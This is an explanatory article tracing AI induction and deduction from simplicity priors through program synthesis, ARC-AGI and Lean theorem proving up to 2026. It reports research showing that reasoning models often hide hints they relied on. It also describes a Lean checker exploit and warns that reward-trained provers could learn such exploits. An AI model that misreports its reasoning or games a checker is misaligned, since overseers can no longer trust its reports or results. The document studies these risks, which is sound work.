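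In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a network with random weights computing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. This offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. When they weakened this bias by changing how the random weights were chosen, the trained networks generalised less well. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that language models, both trained and with random weights, also favoured sequences of low complexity. These results help to explain why networks can learn from real data, which also tend to be simpler than data produced by a function chosen uniformly at random.

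But this preference differs from Solomonoff's. Mingard and colleagues could not compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they used a measure based on a standard method of data compression. Zenil and colleagues argue that such methods detect repetition and other statistical regularities but may miss a short program. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but ordinary compression software cannot shorten them. Networks can miss short programs too. A program needs only a few instructions to check whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones, but networks have great difficulty learning this from examples when the row is long. What is simple for a network depends on its design, much as the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it.

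### Tests of deduction

A likely continuation of a text may not follow logically from its premises. Researchers invent premises to test deduction separately from memory. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), Abulhair Saparov and He He wrote problems about imaginary creatures, such as "Every wumpus is a yumpus", and translated each step of a model's answer into first-order logic. GPT-3 and InstructGPT could usually make single valid steps but had trouble planning. When several valid steps were possible, they often took one that led away from the goal and did not systematically try the others. A resolution prover, by contrast, tries so many steps that it may run out of time.

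Premises that contradict common knowledge cause another kind of error. If all cats are reptiles and all reptiles can fly, it follows that all cats can fly. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models judged arguments more accurately when logic agreed with common beliefs. People show the same tendency. This error cannot occur in resolution, because the rule compares only the form of expressions.

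Irrelevant premises can also mislead a model. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues describe a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On a set of problems with such additions, models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. Deduction is monotonic, so adding a premise cannot invalidate a prover's proof, although it can slow the prover down.

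Models' reasoning on longer problems is harder to assess. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy fell to zero once there were enough discs, even when the prompt contained a correct method. Critics replied that models failed some of these tests because of limits on answer length, since a puzzle with 15 discs takes at least 32,767 moves. *ZebraLogic* (2025), by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, is less open to this objection because the answers to its logic puzzles are small tables. Accuracy also fell sharply as these puzzles grew, and larger models and more computing time only partly offset the decline.

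All the models tested have since been replaced by much stronger ones, including the one that found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm without human input. The tests show which errors a system trained to predict can make, but not how often current models make them.

### Why written steps help

Models usually solve such problems more accurately if they write out intermediate steps. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from that result when producing later tokens. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention this as a way to increase the number of serial computations. Each step is also easier to predict from the previous steps than the final answer is from the problem alone.

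But a written step can still be invalid. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a 10-step chain is free of errors about 90% of the time, and a 100-step chain only about 37% of the time. Models can correct some of their mistakes, so the real figures may be better. A chain that contains an error can also reach the right answer, and training that rewards only right answers then rewards the faulty chain.

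The steps a model writes may not be the ones that determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer into prompts. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Grading every step can therefore give a very different result from grading only the answer. In spring 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts grade language models' full proofs for that year's United States mathematical olympiad. The best model scored 25% and the others scored below 5%, although such models did well in contests that check only a final number. By July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. People still had to check those proofs line by line.

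## 2006–2026: programs inferred from examples and tested by running them

A rule in the form of a program is easier to check than a proof in ordinary language, because a computer can run it on the examples. The basic method is a loop:

1. Propose a program that might explain the examples.
2. Run it on every example input and compare its outputs with the correct ones.
3. If any output is wrong, revise or discard the program and return to step 1.
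4. Otherwise, use the program to predict new cases.

Proposing a program from examples is induction, while running it is deduction, because the program and the input together determine the output. A single wrong output refutes the program, but correct outputs on all the examples do not show that it will be correct on other inputs. Inductive logic programming has the same weakness, even though it tests its rules with a prover.

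### Two programs for one puzzle

Suppose that a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 9, 4, 7 | 4, 7, 9 |

The first example rules out "reverse the list", which would give 2, 1, 3. Two other programs fit all three examples. In Python, `sorted(x)` puts the numbers in ascending order, and `x[1:] + x[:1]` moves the first number to the end. For the new input 2, 5, 1, sorting gives 1, 2, 5 and moving the first number gives 5, 1, 2.

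The programs agree on the examples because each input happens to start with its largest number, followed by the others in order. A thousand more examples like these would not help, because only an input on which the programs disagree can refute one of them.

A preference for short programs, as in the universal prior, would favour sorting, which takes 9 characters, over moving the first number, which takes 13. But sorting is short only because Python has a built-in command for it. In a language without one, moving the first number would probably be shorter.

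### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Sometimes the user can specify what the program should do for every input. In 2006 Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues published a method that uses such a specification to find the most useful examples automatically. Solar-Lezama developed it further in a 2008 doctoral thesis, *Program Synthesis by Sketching*. The user writes a sketch, a program with some parts missing, and the computer fills them in.

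For example, a slow program might add up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The user wants a formula that gives the same result for every n up to 1,000, and guesses that it has the form n × (n + a) / b. The computer has to find a and b:

| Round | Inputs so far | Candidate that fits them | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | Wrong for n = 2, where it gives 4 instead of 3 |
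| 2 | n = 1 and n = 2 | a = 1, b = 2 | Correct for every n up to 1,000 |

Each round searches first for values of a and b that give the right result on the inputs so far, then for an input on which the resulting candidate and the slow program disagree. If the numbers have a limited size, a SAT solver can do both searches. Each counterexample eliminates the current candidate and often many others, so with finitely many candidates the process must end.

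When the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the formula must match the slow program for all 1,000 inputs, even though the search for a and b used only two of them. Verified software depends on the same kind of guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the inputs in the specified range, and if the slow program has a mistake, the formula will reproduce it.

The list puzzle has no specification, so a solver that generates the input 2, 5, 1 cannot determine the correct output. FlashFill, an Excel feature that infers how to reformat text from a few examples, has the same problem and relies on users to notice and correct wrong results.

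### DreamCoder's library

Finding a program can take very long if it has many parts. With 20 basic operations, there are 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, sequences of twelve. Kevin Ellis and colleagues reduced this problem in *DreamCoder* (2020) with a system that learns larger building blocks from the programs it has already found. The system alternates between three activities:

- While "awake", it looks for programs that solve its tasks. A neural network suggests which operations are likely to be useful.
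- In one "sleep" phase, it looks for pieces that several of its programs share and adds them to a library as new operations.
- In another, it makes up random programs from the library and runs them. This produces practice tasks with known solutions, which it uses to train the network.

The prior favours short programs and a small library, so a new operation is worth adding only if it shortens the programs by more than it lengthens the library. If ten programs contain the same twelve steps, writing them out each time takes 120 steps, while storing them once and calling them ten times takes 22. This is the reasoning behind minimum description length. The stored steps are also much easier to find again, since together they are now one choice among 21.

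Solomonoff left it to researchers to decide which concepts should have short codes. DreamCoder learns this automatically, although people still choose its basic operations. Ellis and colleagues applied it to eight kinds of task, including text editing, drawing and finding physical laws.

### Language models as rule-finders

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules involve basic ideas such as movement, symmetry and counting. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles have the same rule, so a program cannot succeed by storing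 rules in advance.

The best early systems searched for programs in small languages designed for these puzzles. Language models made it possible to propose programs in an ordinary language such as Python. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 ARC puzzles. GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules for each puzzle in English, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight programs for each of those. If no program fitted all the examples, GPT-4 saw the errors and revised the programs, up to three times. The researchers compared this with simpler methods and with help from people:

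| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the new grid directly | 17% |
| GPT-4 writes a rule in English, then predicts the grid | 19% |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without stating rules first | 23% |
| The full method | 30% |
| GPT-4 writes programs for the correct rules that people picked from its 64 | 33% |
| GPT-4 writes programs for rules that people wrote | 45% |

GPT-4 proposed a correct rule for 49 of the 100 puzzles, so its direct score of 17% greatly understated its ability to find rules. It had more trouble applying them: when given rules written by people and asked to predict the grid without a program, it solved only 19%. With the same rules and programs to carry them out, it solved 45%. However, an older program that searched a specialised language, without using a language model, solved 43% of the same puzzles.

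Linlu Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023). Language models were very good at proposing rules when a separate program tested the proposals, but they often failed to apply their own rules correctly. Kewei Cheng and colleagues argue in *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) that many tests of induction confuse finding a rule with applying it. Suppose a model sees several sums in base 8 and then has to add 57 and 26, which makes 105. A wrong answer may mean that the model did not recognise base 8, or that it did but made a mistake in carrying.

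Finding the rule could also be the difficult part. In *An Incomplete Loop* (2024), most models got only 10–20% of word meanings right when they had to infer them from example translations. In *InductionBench*, Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested the best models of the time on very simple functions on strings of letters, of the kind that might change every *a* that follows a *c* to *b*. The models still struggled to infer these functions from examples.

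Models have improved greatly since these tests, but examples do not always help them. *FindStatBench* (2026) tested eleven models on writing programs for mathematical functions, given a description and a few examples. For some well-known functions, adding five worked examples reduced a model's success rate from 100% to nearly zero, because the model stopped using the standard program it had produced without them.

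### Writing a program or predicting the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared two ways to solve ARC puzzles. One model wrote programs, which they call induction, and the other predicted the new grid directly, which they call transduction. Both are induction in the broader sense of the word. The two models started from the same 8-billion-weight language model and trained on the same puzzles. To make these puzzles, the researchers wrote 100 to 160 programs by hand and had language models vary and recombine them into up to 400,000 new puzzles.

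In the first experiments, each model mostly solved puzzles that the other did not. New models trained from other random starting points solved much the same puzzles as before, so the difference was not due to chance in training. Programs were better at counting and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

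A program can be tested on the examples, but a direct prediction cannot, so Li and colleagues used a program if any fitted and otherwise relied on the direct prediction. With more training and computing time, the scores on 400 puzzles were:

| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Programs, up to 20,000 per puzzle | 38% |
| Direct prediction | 43% |
| Both combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
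| Best person | 97.8% |

In the same experiment, about 9% of the programs that fitted every example gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In about half of these cases, most of the other programs that fitted the examples were right, so a majority vote would have corrected the mistake. ARC examples are much harder to fit by accident than the three short lists above, because a program has to get every cell of several grids right.

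Writing programs also requires many attempts. The program-writing model solved 4% of the contest's private puzzles when limited to a few hundred programs per puzzle, against 18% for direct prediction. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best systems using either approach alone scored about 40% that year, and that all the top scores came from combining the two.

### ARC-AGI-2

The 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, removed puzzles that a brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 contest with 91.25%.

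*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model separately write and test programs for the same puzzle, and a further step examines their solutions and revises the answers. The system ran without internet access on four graphics processors.

Case and Danger built AlexNot to test how far a program can get without a neural network. It looks for the programs that best compress the examples, an approach similar to minimum description length. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Searching for short programs can therefore still add to a neural network's answers, but AlexNot alone was far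 behind the best systems of 2026.

### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes relative to a human baseline. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

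Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, which is the same for all developers, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In a setup adapted to one developer's models, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long conversations. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the verified scores for March and July. Those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the most recent ones from Faisal:

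| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The standard scores are for comparing models, while the adapted scores show how well a model can do with software that suits it. The adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score at low reasoning effort from 17.5% to 98.0%. Much of its difficulty in the standard setup therefore came from losing track of earlier reasoning, not from an inability to discover rules. A player that forgets which rules it has refuted may test them again. Frieder's agents avoid this by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful pieces of code.

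Other researchers built the loop of proposing and testing programs into the software. Zeng and colleagues have a model write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software and 13.33% without it. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because they reran the model on games where it scored below 80 and kept the better result. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) requires the model to predict the result of each batch of moves before making them. This raised the same model's score on the public games to 85.1%.

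GPT-6 Astra wrote such programs without following one fixed design. ARC Prize describes how the model played a maze game with guards in a third setup, which let it run code. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. It also did well without running code, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in the adapted setup. GPT-4's difficulty in applying a rule without a program therefore does not indicate what current models can do.

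In games, unlike in the earlier puzzles, a player can also choose its own tests. If two programs fit everything seen so far, the player can look for an action for which they predict different results, and try it. In the list puzzle, this would mean asking for the output for 2, 5, 1. But each test can use up actions, and some mistakes may end the game.

The games are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction refutes a program. A program for a rule such as "this medicine helps 70% of patients" has to give probabilities, and judging it takes many cases. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such programs to train models on more than 10,000 problems in ordinary language. Each problem is based on a program with random steps, so the training can reward a model for giving the right degree of confidence.

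## 2017–2026: proofs found by learned models and checked by machine

A formal proof covers every case, and a computer can check each step, whereas a program that gives the right output on every example may still fail on the next input. Since about 2017, researchers have trained models on earlier proofs to guess the next step of a new proof, or the whole proof, while a separate program accepts or rejects each guess. A bad guess wastes time, but it cannot make an invalid proof pass if the checker is correct.

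### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean gained wide attention in 2021 when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked its users to check a complicated new proof. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. He uses it, with help from AI, to check his own papers.

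A user states a theorem and then gives commands called tactics, each of which proves the current goal or replaces it with others. To prove that the square of an even number n is even, three tactics are enough. In words, they are:

| Tactic | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| Write n as k + k | n × n is even |
| Propose k × n as half of n × n | n × n = k × n + k × n |
| Replace n with k + k and apply the rules of algebra | nothing |

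A model can guess wrongly in two ways. If it tries to finish the proof with the rules of algebra at the start, Lean reports an error. If it proposes k as half of n, Lean allows the step, but the new goal, n × n = k + k, is false for n = 4, so no later tactic can complete it.

The tactics produce a complete proof in a basic logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against fixed rules, so the tactics do not have to be reliable.

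Good guesses limit the combinatorial explosion. If ten tactics look plausible at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty tactics. A model that always has the right tactic among its first two guesses reduces this to 2²⁰, or about a million.

### Guidance for resolution-style provers

Researchers first used neural networks in this way to guide provers that search by resolution and related rules. Such a prover has to choose which premises to start with, because a library of 100,000 theorems contains about five billion pairs to combine, while a selection of 100 contains only 4,950. In *DeepMath* (2016), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues trained networks to predict which theorems a proof would need. If the selection leaves out a necessary theorem, the prover may miss the proof. But any proof it finds remains valid when the other premises are added back, because deduction is monotonic.

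The prover also has to choose which clause to work on next. Many provers keep a waiting list, take one clause at a time and combine it with all those they took earlier. They usually prefer short clauses. In *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017), Sarah Loos and colleagues trained networks to choose clauses, using earlier searches with clauses that ended up in a proof as good examples and others as bad ones. The networks were so slow that they worked best when used only for the first part of a search. This raised the share of theorems with an automatic proof in Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, from 56% to 59%.

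Faster learning methods helped much more. Jan Jakubův and Josef Urban reported in *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (2019) that their guidance let a single version of the prover E solve 70% more problems from the Mizar library in the same time. A guided prover can stay complete if it takes the oldest unprocessed clause from time to time, because then every clause is eventually processed.

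A prover can also learn from its own successes, as programs for chess and Go had done. Cezary Kaliszyk and colleagues showed in 2018 that a prover trained this way solved over 40% more problems than an unguided one with the same number of inferences. Huang points out that proving theorems is much harder than playing these games, because the games have a finite number of positions, while a statement containing "for all" can apply to infinitely many objects.

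### AlphaGeometry

Some geometry proofs need a point or line that the problem does not mention. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If D is the midpoint of BC, then triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. But a program has infinitely many points to choose from.

Trieu Trinh and colleagues published AlphaGeometry, a system for proving olympiad geometry theorems, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). A symbolic engine derives everything it can from the given facts by fixed rules. If it does not reach the goal, a language model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint of BC, and the engine runs again. An unhelpful construction may lead the engine to derive irrelevant facts, but not false ones.

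The model learned from examples that the engine itself produced:

1. A program generates a random diagram.
2. The engine derives all the facts it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the program traces back which parts of the diagram its proof used.
4. If the proof used a point that the statement of the fact does not need, the program marks that point as a construction to learn.

AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a symbolic deduction engine with a language model that proposes auxiliary constructions, such as adding a point to the diagram. Its synthetic training data contained 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved such a construction. On 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine alone solved 14 and the complete system solved 25, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. This division works well here because the engine can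 handle the routine deductions, so the model only has to choose constructions.

### AlphaProof's training loop

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, works in Lean and so is not limited to geometry. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in November 2025. Its network learns in these steps:

1. It trains on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people wrote in Lean.
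2. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many problems get several translations, and some of these are wrong.
3. For each statement, AlphaProof tries to find either a proof or a disproof.
4. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A search explores the most promising tactics, and Lean carries them out. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so the search judges that branch by its hardest part.
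5. When Lean accepts a proof or a disproof, the network trains on it.
6. The improved network returns to the statements, and can now solve some that were too hard before.

A mistranslated problem does little harm in this loop because it is still a definite statement, and the network can learn from proving or disproving it. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate millions of variants, such as special cases, and repeat the loop on those before it attempts the original.

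At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

Later systems combined more general language models with Lean. In May 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that one of these systems had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

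Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) in July that models could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because they tended to cover gaps with plausible filler. Lean rejects such filler, and the model can use the error message to try again. Much longer proofs followed within weeks.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after a year spent repairing a gap that a reviewer had found in an earlier version. Formalising the proof means writing out every step that the published versions skip. Such projects used to take years. Thomas Hales and his colleagues took about 11 years to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, finishing in 2014.

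Anthropic announced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote it in 11 days, using a general-purpose research model. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. People occasionally suggested priorities but, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

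The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. The agents wrote these statements themselves, so they risked spending days trying to prove a false one. Other agents usually checked a statement informally before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, for example, one agent was relying on a false claim about the denominators of certain series until another agent pointed out the error.

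The agents' estimates of their own progress were less reliable. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished the part they needed that evening.

The argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. Earlier formal work had already dealt with 4 and with the "regular" primes, which include all odd primes below 37. Together these cases are enough, because every n above 2 is a multiple of some m that is either 4 or an odd prime. If n = mk, then aⁿ is the mth power of aᵏ, so a counterexample for n would give one for m.

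Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalise a more modern proof, compiled the code on a 96-core machine and confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem itself from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure it was true. For him, the news was how quickly machines could now check thousands of pages of published mathematics.

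### Does the code prove the theorem?

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this statement as meaningful, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

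This mistake would be noticed, since no one could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem's conditions accidentally contradict each other, for example by requiring both n < 3 and n > 3, then no case meets them. The theorem is then true whatever it concludes, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, mostly from single prompts. About 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, so no proof assistant had checked them. This fits the view that formal checking catches such errors, but it is weak evidence, because three manuscripts chosen at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

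Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked either. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than that.

The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is harder to state than the Robbins conjecture, which EQP proved in 1996 and which takes three equations. The classification says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its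 staff, had formalised the classification in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor and none invalidated the classification.

About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what Axiom's formal statement means. By mid-November, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally covers too many groups, which would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

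### Bugs in the checker

A bug in a proof checker can make it accept an invalid proof, even of a true statement. Lean can evaluate an expression by its own logical rules or, more quickly, by compiling it to machine code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a case in which the two methods disagreed. For a certain piece of a text, the logical rules gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole text. Combining these results "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean then accepted a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days.

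This trick works only for proofs that rely on compiled code, but Xena also mentions a soundness bug in Lean itself. Such bugs are more serious when a learned model writes the proofs. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger one by accident, but a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof may try millions of unusual steps. Its training will reinforce an exploit just as it reinforces a valid argument.

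One defence against bugs in a proof checker is to check the same proof with several programs, preferably written by different people in different languages. An invalid proof then passes only if every program has a bug that lets it through.

### The Riemann hypothesis

All these precautions were used together in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one particular line, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones. The function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis limits, as tightly as possible, how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

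Claude's first attempt had failed but produced a partial result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the model had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, then found the full proof with Claude. His announcement gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which settles a similar question about curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that have a repeated zero at a single point, as (x − 1)³ does at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a long chain of theta lifts, operations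 that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The limit holds throughout a range from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would conflict with this limit, so there is none.
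3. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so there is none on the left either.

Most of the difficulty is in the first part. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November:

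- **Is the formal statement right?** The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's and found them identical.
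- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

Sutherland (2026) confirmed on the day of the release that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports that six kernels also accepted this version (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

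On the day of the announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, and that nobody could claim to understand it or take responsibility for it. On the first objection, the checks provide about as much certainty as anyone could have in any proof. The second is harder to dismiss, since Alpöge himself wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

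### Verified software and real fluids

Unlike a theorem about primes, a proof about software or fluids is useful only if its assumptions match the real system. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years.

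One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they run a single thread of instructions and the input does not exceed a set size. The proof does not rule out crashes outside those conditions. For example, a program that copies its input into a space of 1,024 bytes without checking the length could be proved safe for all inputs of up to 1,000 bytes, but an input of 1,025 bytes could still crash it. A proof about memory errors also does not establish that the program calculates the right answer or that the chip behaves as its description says.

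Limiting input size can make checking much easier, because an automatic solver can in principle cover the finitely many inputs that remain. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the usual trade-off between automatic solvers and proof assistants. Automatic solvers handle only simple logical languages, but they are predictable enough for Amazon to run one a billion times a day in its security controls. Proof assistants can express almost anything, including a guarantee for inputs of every length, but experts used to have to write the proofs. Models that write Lean reduce that work, though people still have to decide which property to prove and under what conditions.

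In physics, too, Lean can check what follows from a set of equations but not whether the equations describe the world. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as the speed of the fluid, grows without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean has checked the result. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorem as a "forced" blow-up, meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while water consists of molecules, so the equations no longer describe water close to a blow-up, and the theorem does not predict infinite speeds in real water.

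### Which theorems are worth proving

A checker accepts a trivial theorem as readily as an important one. During the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents proved about 30,300 statements and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. People had chosen the goal, which determined which statements were useful. They also had good reasons to be interested in the Riemann hypothesis, since thousands of published results assume it. The results that need only the version Alpöge proved are now theorems, but those that assume it for broader families of functions are still unproved.

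A model could learn from the history of mathematics which questions tend to be fruitful. But that would be an inductive judgement, and no proof assistant could check it.

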